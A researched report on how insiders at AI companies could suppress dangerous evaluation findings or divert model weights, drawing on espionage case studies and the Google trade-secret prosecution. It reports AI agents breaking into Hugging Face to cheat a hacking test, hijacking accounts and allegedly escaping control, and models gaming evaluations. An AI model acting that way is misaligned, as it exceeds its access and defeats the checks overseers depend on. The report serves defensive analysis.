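# How insiders at AI companies could hide dangerous findings or divert model weights

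## What insider concealment is and who could do it

Insider concealment at an AI company is the abuse of a trusted position to hide what a model can do, or to secretly take the model or confidential information about it. Companies that build advanced AI models test them for dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and the people who run the tests know the results before anyone else. Some employees can also copy the model. Most of these people will presumably never abuse their position, but regulators, the public and often the company's own managers depend on them for information about the models.

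In security work, an insider is a person whose job gives them authorized access to an organization's systems, information or premises. US agencies define the term broadly. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) collects their official definitions, which count harm whether the insider causes it "wittingly or unwittingly", and even if the insider believes the act is righteous. A "special understanding" of the organization also counts as access. An engineer who knows which records nobody checks, for example, has an advantage that won't appear in a list of permissions. The paper argues that AI models with such access are now insiders too, but the subject here is people.

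Privileged access means access beyond that of ordinary staff, such as permission to change test results or read model weights. The weights are the numbers a model learned in training, and anyone with a copy can run the model. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for regulating advanced AI, says they amount to a single computer file. Obtaining that file is equivalent to having trained the model, without spending hundreds of millions of dollars. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, lists securing weights against the most capable attackers among the hardest problems in AI security. An outside thief has to break in first, while an insider already has valid credentials and knows the systems, as *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) points out.

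### The path of a dangerous finding

A dangerous finding is evidence that a model has a harmful ability, behaves unsafely or has caused an incident. Many such findings come from evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do or how it behaves. Staff may run these tests before or after release, but before release, few people outside the company can check the results. Developers use their newest models internally for weeks or months before releasing them, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026). OpenAI used GPT-4 for roughly six months before launch. Anthropic used an early version of Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, internally from February 24, 2026, and announced the model on April 7.

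Suppose a company wants to know whether its new model could help a novice produce a pathogen. Companies divide this work differently, so the path described below is simplified. The ways a finding could stop along that path are mostly inferred from who holds the finding at each point.

The person who chooses which tests to run, usually someone on an evaluation team, also chooses which version of the model to test. Developers keep "helpful-only" variants, which lack the safety filters of the public product. A filtered model may refuse every question about pathogens, and those refusals show little about what it could do without the filters. Anthropic, according to Delaney and colleagues, used a helpful-only snapshot of Mythos Preview in a virology trial. A tester who didn't want to find a dangerous capability could avoid a bad result, without making any false statement, by testing only the filtered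 version or dropping the pathogen test for lack of time.

Next, one or two engineers run the test and hold the raw output. They could give the model too few attempts or poor tools, or discard an alarming run as faulty. Test runs do fail for technical reasons, so discarding one is routine. Telling an honest deletion from a dishonest one requires an audit log, which is a record of who did what on a system and when, kept by the company so that others can check it later.

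Scoring leaves more room for judgment. A grader decides whether a half-correct laboratory protocol counts as a success, and repeatedly counting such answers as failures can bring a worrying score under the company's threshold. Someone with privileged access could also change the score directly. Two-person approval, which requires a second authorized person to consent to a sensitive action, makes this harder to do alone, but it does little if both people want the same result.

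Then the team writes up the result, and most readers see the summary instead of the data. An author can report an average that hides the worst case, or put the crucial caveat where nobody will look. A reassuring summary can also be honest but wrong. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found in the *International AI Safety Report* that models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations than before, so dangerous abilities could go undetected. A report that finds no danger can therefore come from a harmless model, a failed test or a dishonest tester, and readers may not be able to tell which from the report alone.

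Internal review brings in safety leads, security staff and lawyers. Once several people know about a finding, deleting it is a poor way to stop it. Delay works better, as when a reviewer asks for one more repeat of the experiment while the launch date stays the same. But warnings also stall when nobody is trying to suppress them. According to OpenAI's disclosure, its models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a hacking evaluation in July 2026, looking for secret information that would help them cheat on the test. Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026) dates the first signs to May, when OpenAI's agents had already hijacked user accounts and probed the site. OpenAI acknowledged that some early signs of unauthorized behavior should have triggered a faster response, according to IBTimes' *OpenAI Rogue Agents Hacked Hugging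 Face In July* (2026), but that doesn't show that anybody hid them.

Senior managers decide whether to release a model. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies released models with additional safeguards after tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices developing biological weapons. In those cases, decision-makers saw the finding and acted on it. Managers who want a different outcome can limit who sees the result or conclude that the evidence falls short of the threshold. They also decide earlier whether to let staff use the model widely inside the company, a decision that gets less attention. Delaney and colleagues explain that, under California's and New York's laws for AI developers, companies should review their safeguards at that point too.

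Disclosure to regulators, business partners and the public comes last, and legal and communications staff usually handle it. They can leave the finding out or describe it so vaguely that no reader would act on it. An independent evaluator, an outside body that tests a developer's models or investigates its incidents, reduces their control because it has its own findings. METR, one such body, had access to GPT-5 for three weeks before its release. In the Hugging Face case, the victim had a similar effect. Its staff had detected the intrusion and begun containing it before the two companies' teams made contact, and KQED quotes a post that Hugging Face published on July 16, after which nobody at OpenAI could have kept the break-in wholly secret.

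If this path is roughly right, a single person can most easily stop a finding early on, when the fewest others know about it. Stopping it later takes either several people who agree to do so or one person with authority over the others.

### Suppression, diversion and the people behind them

Insider concealment covers two different acts, suppression and diversion. Suppression is keeping a dangerous finding from people who need it to make decisions, by omission, delay, alteration or deletion. Diversion is copying or moving weights or technical secrets to a place the organization has not authorized. Security staff can look for the transfer in a diversion, but suppression may not involve moving any files.

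Writers on AI security have named diversion more clearly than concealment. Delaney and colleagues sort the harms from internal models into sabotage of the company's own AI research, catastrophic misuse, and the unauthorized copying of weights, after which a thief can retrain the model to remove its safety measures. They don't list hiding a test result separately. It fits best under sabotage, which includes undermining safety research, but they seem to have in mind someone very different from a researcher who quietly drops one bad run.

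Who would hide findings or divert weights depends on what they stand to gain. An individual may want money, a better job or the favor of a foreign government. *OpenAI says ex-employee took device files before returning to Apple* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes OpenAI's allegation that a former employee sent more than 100 files about an unreleased device to personal accounts and pitched the device to Apple. This is only an allegation, and the files concerned hardware, but it suggests why someone seeking private gain would more naturally divert weights than hide findings. Stolen plans can be sold, but people usually have little to gain from hiding a test result unless their bonus or reputation depends on the launch.

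A team protecting its project can hide a dangerous finding without anyone lying. Its members have spent months on a model and believe in it, so an alarming score looks to them like a flaw in the test. One member questions the grading, another suggests a rerun, and the team reports only the rerun. Two-person approval offers little protection here because the second person is a colleague with the same stake in the project.

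Managers who fear delay, lawsuits and bad press for the company can suppress a finding with ordinary instructions about who may read a document or when the review will end. The usual defense is an insider-threat program, which combines vetting, monitoring, investigation and staff support to prevent abuse of access. But the program generally answers to the same managers, so it is poorly suited to stopping them. Staff who object need a reporting channel that bypasses the people who gave the instruction and lets them raise concerns elsewhere in the organization or with an authority.

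These motives can mix. A researcher with valuable shares in the company might hide a test result both for personal gain and out of loyalty to the team, and nobody could tell from the missing result which motive was at work. The distinction matters mainly for choosing a remedy, because monitoring junior staff more closely doesn't stop executives from ordering concealment.

### Secrecy that protects people, and whistleblowing

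Some results should not be made public. If an evaluation produced a working protocol for a pathogen, publishing it would do the harm the test was meant to prevent. Delaney and colleagues apply the same reasoning to security. They recommend that developers describe their defenses against insiders to regulators in a confidential annex, because a public description could show malicious insiders how to evade those defenses.

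Secrecy is justified when it keeps dangerous details from people who might use them but still lets decision-makers see the finding. It becomes suppression when decision-makers don't get the finding. Anthropic, for example, gave Mythos Preview to a small set of cybersecurity partners and did not plan to make it generally available, but it published the reason, which was that the model could find and exploit unknown software flaws by itself.

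The hard cases are those where someone cites danger to hide something embarrassing, because a page redacted for safety looks the same as one redacted to avoid embarrassment. The best check is probably whether someone with no stake in the launch and the authority to object has read the unredacted version.

Whistleblowing is the opposite of suppression, because a whistleblower takes a concern to someone who can act on it, often against the wishes of superiors. In an audit log, though, it can resemble diversion, since both may begin with an employee copying confidential documents. The two differ in content, recipient and purpose, but logs are a poor record of purpose. The broad official definitions of insider harm don't help to distinguish them. Pistillo and colleagues list sending classified reports to online news outlets alongside passing counterintelligence to an enemy state as examples of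 such harm. A company that copied this approach unchanged could treat an employee who reports a suppressed finding as the threat.

### How much direct evidence exists

Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. That changed slightly in October 2026, when Fireworks AI, a company that runs AI models for other businesses, suffered two breaches. The company said the intrusion had affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts, according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). A Chinese-language report, *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026), describes the incomplete models as the unfinished model weights of a few customers.

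Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reported that the models involved were unfinished and belonged to customers, and that investigators traced the attack to a well-known criminal group that wanted money. The case is quite different from an employee stealing a leading company's best model, but it is relevant to insider threats because the intruders in the early-October breach used internal Fireworks credentials. An outsider with an employee's credentials can be hard for a monitoring system to distinguish from the employee.

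In 2026, US agencies also accused six Chinese companies of extracting capabilities from American models on an industrial scale, according to IBTimes UK's *US Names Six Chinese AI Firms* (2026). This need not involve stolen weights or an insider, because a rival can put vast numbers of questions to a model and train another on the answers.

Evidence that insiders take other technical secrets is firmer. A jury convicted a former Google engineer of taking more than 2,000 pages of AI trade secrets, according to Axios' *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets for China* (2026). Yahoo has sued a former engineer over hundreds of thousands of pages of source code, according to the TrojAI report, but the accusation has not been proven. Prosecutors have also charged an OpenAI engineer over a hidden audio recorder, according to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for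 Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). The engineer is contesting the case, as Combs (2026) reported in *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond*.

Suppression by a lone researcher is much less well documented. None of these proceedings has established that an AI researcher hid a dangerous finding, and none depends on whether one did. California's suit against OpenAI is the closest in subject. It accuses the company of unsafe testing and alleges that agents escaped control more than 80 times, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* (2026). But the defendant is the company, and the claims remain allegations.

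The lack of public cases of a lone researcher burying a result offers little reassurance, because the record would look the same whether this had never happened or had been done successfully. Investigators may find a stolen file on a personal account or at a competitor, but a test that nobody ran leaves nothing to find. Judging how likely such concealment is requires looking at fields where investigators have had decades to collect insider cases.

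## What collected insider cases show about motives and warning signs

Three groups have spent years collecting insider cases: a research team at Carnegie Mellon University, a US Defense Department center that studies spies, and a British security agency. Although none of them set out to study AI researchers, many of the people in their files were engineers, analysts or computer staff with access to something valuable, so the files are probably the best available guide to who might divert model weights. They are a weaker guide to who might hide a dangerous finding, because the insider acted against the employer in almost every case, and someone who hides a finding may be trying to help the company.

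### What the collections contain

Carnegie Mellon University's CERT team sorts cases by what the insider did. Its *Insider Threat or Insider Risk* (2020) defines theft of intellectual property as using computer systems to steal material such as source code, engineering designs or scientific formulas, which would cover model weights. It defines fraud as changing, adding or deleting an organization's data without authorization for personal gain, which would cover a tester who deleted an alarming result to protect a bonus. A tester who deleted it out of loyalty to the team might count as a saboteur, since CERT's examples of sabotage include deleting information. Someone who never ran the test wouldn't fit any of these categories.

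CERT also worked with the US Secret Service on studies of single industries. CU Times' *Greed Most Common Reason for Insider Crimes in Financial Services* (2004) reports the results for financial firms. Insiders had planned 81% of the cases, and in 85% someone else, such as a coworker, friend or relative, knew at least some of what was going on.

The Defense Department set up its personnel security research center, PERSEREC, in 1986, after the arrest of John Walker, a Navy radioman who had spied for 20 years. In *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans*, Herbig (2017) analyzed 209 Americans who committed espionage or related offenses between 1947 and 2015. Sixty-eight began before 1980, 74 in the 1980s and 67 from 1990 on. The 209 include people who leaked to the press, broke export controls or took trade secrets, as well as spies in the usual sense.

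A later study, *The Resource Exfiltration Project* (Jaros, Rhyner and colleagues, 2019), examined 83 people who removed Defense Department material without permission. All were arrested after November 1985 and had pleaded guilty or lost in court by the end of 2017. The two PERSEREC studies share some cases (Dongfan Chung, an engineer who wanted to help China, appears in both), so their agreement on a point isn't independent confirmation. Both also rely mainly on public sources, which leave large gaps. Jaros and colleagues coded 392 variables for each person but couldn't establish whether 42 of the 83 were married.

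The British collection is the Insider Data Collection Study, which the Centre for the Protection of National Infrastructure (CPNI) published in 2013. CPNI's *Reducing Insider Risk* says staff reviewed cases from the UK and overseas to learn how and why they happened and what could have prevented them. CPNI's successor, the National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), still relies on the study, and its *Insider Risk Guidance* lists newer tools but no newer case collection. NPSA's training material gives the study's conclusions without numbers, so the counts that follow are American.

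### Money and what comes with it

Money is the most common motive in both PERSEREC studies, but only seven of Herbig's 67 recent offenders acted for money alone. The table counts people, and a person with several motives appears in several rows, except in the column for main motives.

| Motive | Herbig: main motive, began 1990–2015 (67 people) | Herbig: any motive, same people | Jaros and colleagues: any motive (79 people with a known motive) |
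|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 25 | 37 | 40 |
| Loyalty to another country or cause | 24 | 30 | 9 for divided loyalty, 25 for ideology |
| Grievance or revenge | 10 | 20 | 13 |
| Pleasing or winning over someone | 7 | 22 | 9 |
| Recognition | 1 | 18 | 11, together with excitement |
| Better career | no such category | no such category | 13 |

In Herbig's summary, money makes up 28% of all the motives that coders listed for the recent group, but 37 of the 67 people, or 55%, had money among their reasons. The ranking of motives is also somewhat uncertain, because coders worked from written accounts instead of interviews. For some people, the only evidence is what they said after their arrest, when, as Herbig notes, spies tend to view their past intentions generously.

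It's hard to say how much of the money motive was need and how much was greed. Herbig found reports of debt trouble for 68 of the 209 people, or 33%. Jaros and colleagues concluded that greed explained their cases better than debt did, because the financial warning signs in the government's vetting guidelines turned up so seldom. But 21 of their 83 people, or 25%, showed at least one of those signs, so the two studies' numbers are closer than their conclusions. In both studies, a check for debt would have missed most of the offenders.

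Few got rich. Since 1990, 68% of Herbig's offenders received no payment at all, in many cases because investigators intercepted them first.

The ideology category, like the official definitions of insider harm, mixes people who expose wrongdoing with people who serve a foreign power. Jaros and colleagues include Thomas Drake, who leaked classified information because he opposed domestic spying and whom many people would call a whistleblower. Chung, by contrast, was an engineer who was proud of having saved Boeing money and said after the arrest that the aim had only ever been to help China, never to hurt the United States.

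Recognition was the main motive for only one of Herbig's recent offenders, but 18 had it among their motives. Gregg Bergersen, a Pentagon weapons analyst, gave secrets to Tai Shen Kuo, a businessman who was passing them to a contact in China. Kuo told Bergersen that the information was going to Taiwan, paid for restaurants and gambling trips, and offered him a partnership in a consulting firm. Herbig ranks money first among Bergersen's motives, followed by a wish to please a generous friend and the hope of a better career. An AI researcher who shared technical secrets with a friendly startup founder might be in much the same position and might not think of it as espionage.

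### When they turned

Most of these insiders didn't take the job in order to steal. Jaros and colleagues found signs of such a plan in nine of 83 cases, and some of those nine were already employees who turned down promotions to keep their access. The true share of planted insiders could be higher, since a trained agent is presumably harder to catch than an employee who improvises.

This limits what checks at hiring can do. *AI Security Priorities* lists "personnel vetting adapted for access to sensitive AI capabilities" among its priority areas. Such vetting might catch a planted spy, but most of the people in the PERSEREC files would probably have passed without lying, because they hadn't yet decided to do anything wrong.

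In 20 of the 83 cases, trouble at work, such as a demotion, a revoked clearance or a refused leave request, contributed to the decision. Herbig describes a buildup in two stages, in which a problem grows for months and then a smaller event prompts the person to act. For example, someone going through an expensive divorce may resist the idea of selling secrets until another lawyer's bill arrives.

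Another dangerous time is when insiders leave a job. Herbig cites evidence that they often choose this moment to steal or do damage, even when they leave voluntarily. John Charlton, a Lockheed engineer unhappy with the terms of an early retirement in 1989, took classified documents home and years later offered them to undercover FBI agents for $100,000. Brian Orr, a computer engineer at an Air Force laboratory, retired after losing access to classified work in 2011 and took data that could have helped someone disrupt military satellites. He sold the data to an undercover agent for $5,000.

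CERT's researchers have found that insiders who steal intellectual property tend to do it around the time they resign, and advise employers to check what departing staff copied in roughly the month around their resignation. People leaving to join or start a competitor have a use for the material and a last chance to take it. Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer convicted by a jury of stealing AI secrets, was building his own company. Checking what departing staff copied might also catch someone taking model weights. Technical know-how is harder to protect because people can memorize it, as ten of the offenders in Jaros and colleagues' study did.

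### What colleagues saw

In 32 of the 83 cases, someone noticed worrying behavior, or a change in behavior, before the arrest. Someone reported it in 23 of those cases, and there is no evidence that anyone did in the other nine. Twenty-one offenders talked about what they were doing to someone who was neither an accomplice nor a handler, most often a friend or colleague.

A reporting rate of 23 in 32 is almost certainly too high for insiders in general, because it covers only people whom the authorities caught, and a colleague's report may be the reason they were caught. *Economic Espionage*, from MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the US government, describes an experiment that avoids this problem. The researchers sent employees three messages, modeled on real approaches by foreign adversaries, in which a supposed recruiter became steadily more explicit. Employees reported no more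 than 39% of the incidents.

Some of the reluctance to report colleagues comes from ordinary decency. In a 1994 opinion poll that Herbig describes, half of the respondents said they would immediately report a person who broke security rules, and half said they would first advise the person to stop. People in later focus groups said they would report behavior that was serious and clearly related to security, such as keeping classified papers at home, but they saw less reason to report a colleague's drinking or marital problems. Some people also fear retaliation.

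If AI staff think the same way, they would probably report a colleague who copied model weights to a personal drive. They would be much less likely to report one who discarded a bad test run, because discarding runs is routine and the link to security is hard to see.

### The critical path

In a 2015 article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, Eric Shaw and Laura Sellers arranged observations like these into a sequence they call the critical path. NPSA's *Insider Risk Mitigation Digital Learning* teaches a very similar sequence.

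It starts with predispositions, meaning traits or circumstances that make a person cope badly with pressure. NPSA's examples are psychological problems and the lack of a support network. *Psychology of Espionage*, an article on the CIA's website, adds thrill seeking, a sense of entitlement and a desire for power. It also lists traits that lower the risk: a calm temperament and a strong sense of responsibility.

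Stress comes next. It can be personal, professional or financial, and good events can cause it too. Shaw's lists of stressors include marriage and promotion alongside divorce and demotion, because adapting to any large change takes energy.

When predisposed people come under stress, they usually begin to behave in concerning ways. They may become hostile, withdraw from colleagues or try to open files that their job doesn't require.

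The employer's response comes last, and it can make things worse. *The Psychology of Insider Risk*, a book on investigating such cases, describes four ways managers can fail. They may not recognize the risk, recognize it but not investigate, investigate but not act, or act in a way that escalates the conflict. NPSA notes that a bad response also becomes a new source of stress, which can start the cycle again.

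Suppose a company moves an engineer who takes criticism badly off its most important AI model. The engineer starts picking fights in meetings and downloading documents about the old project. If the manager ignores this, the downloads continue, and if the manager humiliates the engineer in front of the team, the grievance grows. Talking to the engineer privately and promptly removing access they no longer need might stop the escalation. The most useful part of this model of insider behavior is that it identifies several points where an employer can intervene before any crime.

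The model is much less convincing as a way of predicting who will offend. NPSA says the insider was under some form of pressure in almost all the events it has studied, but a great many employees are under pressure in any given year. NPSA itself says that not everyone on the path becomes a threat. The claim about employers' responses has the least support because, as Herbig notes, information about the organizations where spies worked is usually sparse or missing.

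### Lessons from nuclear sites

*A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (2014), by Matthew Bunn and Scott Sagan, focuses more on employers. It was written for managers of nuclear security but also uses cases from intelligence agencies, banks, casinos, drug companies and politicians' bodyguards. One lesson, in Herbig's account of the guide, is not to assume that serious insider problems happen only in other organizations. Casinos and diamond mines expect staff to steal and guard against it, but nuclear and intelligence organizations tend to think of their staff as a carefully chosen, loyal elite, so they can miss the threat. India's prime minister Indira Gandhi insisted on keeping trusted Sikh bodyguards, and they assassinated her in 1984.

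AI companies probably resemble the nuclear organizations more than the casinos. They hire selectively, and many of their staff believe in a shared mission, which makes it awkward to ask whether a respected colleague could be hiding something.

Another lesson is not to assume that people follow security rules. Bunn and Sagan describe guards asleep at their desks and doors propped open at nuclear facilities. Rules compete with production targets, deadlines and good relations among colleagues, and both managers and junior staff bend them. Bunn and Sagan advise looking at what the organization actually rewards. This seems to me the lesson most relevant to suppression. A company may require a record of every evaluation run, but if it praises only the people who finish before launch, some staff will leave runs unrecorded without any malice.

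### How much a warning sign is worth

Lists of warning signs are based on people who were caught, and the PERSEREC studies have no comparison group of innocent employees. A third of the spies had trouble with debt, but the studies don't show how many loyal colleagues did. The lists also overrepresent traits that get people caught. Unexplained wealth attracts investigators, so it is probably more common among captured spies than among those who were never caught. And 28 of the 83 people in Jaros and colleagues' study had at some point dealt with an undercover agent or informant, so the cases partly show what kind of person falls for a sting.

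Even a very good warning sign will flag mostly innocent people when wrongdoers are rare. In a company with 3,000 staff, three of them wrongdoers, a sign that flags 80% of wrongdoers and only 2% of everyone else would flag about 60 innocent people and two or three wrongdoers. Nobody has shown that any sign in these collections works that well.

- Among the three wrongdoers, it flags 0.8 × 3 = 2.4, or about two.
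- Among the other 2,997 people, it flags 0.02 × 2,997, or about 60.
- The chance that a flagged person is guilty is 2.4 ÷ 62.4, which is under 4%.

An employee flagged by this sign is nearly 40 times as likely to be guilty as one picked at random, which may justify a discreet look at the access logs. But about 25 of every 26 people flagged are innocent, so the sign doesn't justify an accusation.

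Debt is a far worse warning sign. If it affects a third of wrongdoers and a tenth of other staff (the second figure is a guess), it flags one wrongdoer and about 300 innocent people. Requiring two signs together can help a lot. With two unrelated signs, each as good as the one above, the company would flag about two wrongdoers and one innocent person. But real signs are seldom unrelated. A divorce can bring debt, anger and absences, so an innocent employee can show all three at once.

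Some warning signs seem strong only because they describe the crime itself. All 83 people in the Jaros study had broken rules on handling protected information, but usually by taking the material, when it was too late to prevent anything. Other signs would work poorly at AI companies in particular. Forty-four of the 83 had foreign contacts that could have exposed them to pressure, but leading AI companies recruit from all over the world, so checking for such contacts would flag a large part of the research staff, nearly all of them innocent.

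Personality is no easier to use as a warning sign. *Assessing the Mind of the Malicious Insider*, a paper from INSA, an American association of intelligence agencies and contractors, acknowledges that risky traits lead to malicious acts relatively rarely. It also raises the question of how closer monitoring affects privacy and morale.

### Supportive management as prevention

If it is this hard to predict who will turn against an employer, it may be better to give fewer people a reason to. Carnegie Mellon University's *Malicious Insiders by Motive, Collusion, Recruitment, and Disgruntlement* (2017) refers readers to a 2016 CERT report, *The Critical Role of Positive Incentives for Reducing Insider Threats*. In that report, Andrew Moore and colleagues argued that employers who rely too heavily on surveillance and punishment can feed the resentment they are trying to contain. In their research,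 whether people believed that the organization valued them and cared about their well-being seemed to matter more than how engaged they were in their work or how connected they felt to coworkers.

The research was exploratory and can't show that better management caused fewer incidents. Companies that treat staff well may differ from others in many ways, including how hard they look for wrongdoing. Still, the other collections also suggest a link between management and incidents. The British study found some disaffection in many of its cases and concluded that managers had contributed to it by leaving grievances unresolved. Jaros and colleagues recommend training in calming conflicts for the people who deliver disciplinary notices, and help for employees returning to normal work after a demotion or suspension. They also want security staff on hand when someone is fired, to make sure the person's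 access ends.

When most alarms are false, offering support has a practical advantage over investigating. If a company has 62 stressed employees and 60 are innocent, offering help to everyone may well leave those 60 better off, whereas investigating everyone may cause some of the grievances the company was worried about.

But good management probably does little to stop a loyal team from suppressing dangerous findings, and could even make suppression more likely. People who love their employer and trust their colleagues have more reason to protect a launch and less reason to suspect that anyone is hiding something.

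### Which motives fit hiding a finding

Loyalty to an employer seems the most natural motive for hiding dangerous findings, but these collections could not have measured it. It hardly appears in the PERSEREC tables because the offenders in them acted against their employer or their country. Other motives in the collections apply to AI insiders to varying degrees.

Of the motives in these cases, the wish to please someone probably applies best to AI companies. It was among the motives of 22 of the 67 recent offenders Herbig studied, and it can arise without a foreign handler. A researcher who knows that the head of the project wants good news can describe a worrying result as inconclusive. Career hopes work similarly, because a person who delays a launch may be passed over for the next promotion.

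A desire for recognition could also motivate insiders at AI companies. Secret Service/CERT (2008) describe an employee in the technology sector who wanted to save the day and impress a supervisor. Someone whose reputation depends on a model, or on a method meant to make it safe, might hide evidence that the model or method doesn't work.

Money can motivate people to steal model weights or to hide dangerous findings, but the evidence differs. A thief's dealings with a buyer or new employer usually produce messages, meetings or payments that investigators can find. Someone who hides a finding may profit through a bonus or a rising share price, but so do hundreds of colleagues who hid nothing, so unexplained affluence would be useless as a sign of suppression.

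Ideology could lead an insider to hide findings or to divert weights. An employee who thinks a rival country must not get ahead might hide a result that would slow the company down, while one who thinks the company has too much power might leak the weights. Loyalty to a foreign state is a far more plausible motive for stealing weights than for hiding findings, although an agent could conceivably hide a security flaw so that others could exploit it.

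Revenge is mostly a motive for theft, sabotage and leaks. Hiding a dangerous finding helps the employer, at least until something goes wrong, and an angry employee would hurt the company more by making the finding public. A company that treats resentment as its main warning sign may therefore watch the people most likely to report a suppressed result and overlook those suppressing it, who may seem content.

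## Two prosecutions for taking AI secrets: Google and OpenAI

The best-documented insider case at an AI company is that of Linwei Ding, a Google engineer who copied confidential documents about the company's AI supercomputers while building a business in China. A jury heard the evidence against him, and a judge later threw out half of its verdict. Prosecutors also accuse Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer, of hiding a recording device in a conference room. Much less is certain about his case, which has not gone before a jury.

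### Ding's second career

Google hired Ding in 2019 to work on the software for its supercomputing data centers, where it trains AI models such as Gemini. The software links thousands of chips and divides work among them. According to the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), Ding's job gave him permission to read confidential documents about the chips, the software and the AI models that ran on them.

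Ding was looking for another job long before he took any documents. The Wire China, a magazine that covers China's economy, reconstructed what happened from the trial evidence. He began talking to a recruiter in China in August 2020, and between 2021 and early 2022 the recruiter introduced him to six companies, with little success. One of them, Meituan, thought he had too little research experience with GPUs, the chips most widely used for AI.

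In May 2022 he had a video call with Yuan Ye, the chairman of Rongshu, a Beijing startup. On May 21 he uploaded to a personal account 129 files of notes copied from Google's internal documents, and by July he had uploaded nearly 600. In June, Rongshu offered him the job of chief technology officer at 100,000 yuan a month (about $14,800) plus a bonus and stock. He accepted and didn't tell Google.

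That August, Yuan asked Ding to tell Rongshu's software team about Google's internal document library. Ding preferred to wait until he was in China. He said that the documents were confidential, but that knowledge was not once a person had left the job. At the time, Ding still worked at Google and had already uploaded hundreds of documents.

Ding was in China from late October 2022 to late March 2023, helping Rongshu look for investors. None of the firms he and Yuan approached that spring invested, and one wanted a more detailed technical explanation. Ding left Rongshu in late April. By the end of May he was running his own company, Zhisuan, which planned to sell software for managing large groups of AI chips.

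Zhisuan won a place at MiraclePlus, a Beijing program that invests in startups. Prosecutors said Ding deceived MiraclePlus as well as Google. Zhisuan's application included a video in which he presented technology that Google had built. It also listed as a reference a Google vice president he had never met, with an email address that prosecutors said Ding had set up himself. In November 2023 he told an audience of investors in Beijing that fewer than ten people in the world could build computing platforms on this scale and that he was one of them. In a document from the same week, quoted in the US Department of Justice's indictment, Zhisuan wrote of Google's platform, "we just need to replicate and upgrade it."

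The government counted 1,255 copied documents, about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer's AI secrets case*. It argued that 105 of them contained trade secrets. These described Google's chips, the software that combines them into a supercomputer, and a specialized network card. They could help a rival build the machines that train a model, but they weren't model weights. Weights would also have been harder to take this way, because nobody can copy them out as notes.

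### What Google's controls caught

Google did not become suspicious until December 2023, when Ding uploaded 66 more files to a second personal account. Some contained information about Google employees, so the security team suspected he might be leaving and planning to recruit colleagues. On December 8 an investigator, Bradley Fuller, questioned him by video. It was 9 a.m. in California and 1 a.m. in China, where Ding actually was. Fuller later testified that the room was very dark and Ding was slightly disheveled.

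Ding said he had no other job and wasn't looking for one. He signed a statement saying he had permanently deleted all the Google information in his possession, and Fuller closed the case, according to The Wire China.

On December 14 Ding booked a one-way flight to Beijing for January 7, and he resigned on December 26. Three days later Google received a tip about his presentation to investors. It cut off his access, searched his past activity and found the earlier uploads. The FBI searched his home on January 6, the day before his flight.

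| Control at Google | What happened in Ding's case |
|---|---|
| Confidentiality agreement, code of conduct and training | Ding signed both documents in 2019 and broke them three years later |
| Access limited by job | His job gave him the access he needed |
| Monitoring of file transfers | It missed a year of uploads, then flagged 66 files in December 2023 |
| Activity logs | They recorded the earlier uploads, but investigators found these only on December 29 |
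| Badge records | They showed Ding at the office on three days when he was in China |
| Cameras | They showed another employee scanning his badge, once investigators checked |
| Interview and signed statement | Ding lied, and the investigator believed him or at least closed the case |

The logs could have exposed Ding three weeks earlier. When he signed the statement on December 8, Google already held the records that contradicted it, but apparently nobody compared the two. The delay mattered because, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he downloaded the stolen secrets to his personal computer less than two weeks before resigning, which means after the interview.

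Google compared the place where an employee logged in with the place where the employee's badge was used, and it limited network access for staff traveling in China. Ding uploaded files from China in early December, and someone scanned his badge in California on December 4, 6 and 8. The indictment describes both safeguards but mentions no alert from either. They may have failed, or may have produced a warning that nobody followed up.

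The person who scanned the badge was a former intern of Ding's, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). The former intern told Google that Ding had asked for the favor, and may have known nothing about the documents. Even so, the case fits the Secret Service and CERT finding that in most financial-sector cases someone else knew at least part of what was happening. A former intern might find it hard to refuse someone more senior, let alone report them.

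Google's best lead was an outside tip, but Google could have found the same information itself. MiraclePlus had published a profile of Ding and his company the day after the presentation, more than a month before the tip.

### A verdict that the judge cut in half

Prosecutors charged Ding in March 2024 with four counts of stealing trade secrets. In February 2025 they expanded the charges to seven counts of theft and seven of economic espionage, one of each for every category of secret. Both crimes involve knowingly taking a trade secret. For theft, prosecutors must also show that the defendant meant to benefit someone other than the owner and knew the owner would be harmed. Economic espionage instead requires proof that the defendant intended or knew that the act would benefit a foreign government or a body acting for it.

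Ding asked the court to dismiss the espionage charges, arguing that no foreign government had sponsored or coordinated the theft. Judge Vince Chhabria refused, ruling that the law doesn't require foreign sponsorship or coordination, Courthouse News reported. Prosecutors still had to prove what Ding intended or knew.

The trial took 11 days in January 2026. Ding's lawyers didn't deny that he had copied documents and started a business. They said the copies were personal notes he had kept to remember his work. They also argued that the material didn't qualify as trade secrets because more than 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of the documents, Google's confidentiality labels were incoherent, and some of the information was already public in patents.

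The defense also said that Ding had never used, transferred or tried to sell the documents. Prosecutors offered no evidence that he had sent the alleged secrets to anybody, or even opened the notes after uploading them. They relied instead on the timing of his uploads. According to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent* (2026), they told the jury that when investors asked for more technical detail, Ding uploaded more documents. Their expert witnesses said the material would let him skip large parts of the design work. The jury deliberated for three hours and convicted him on all 14 counts.

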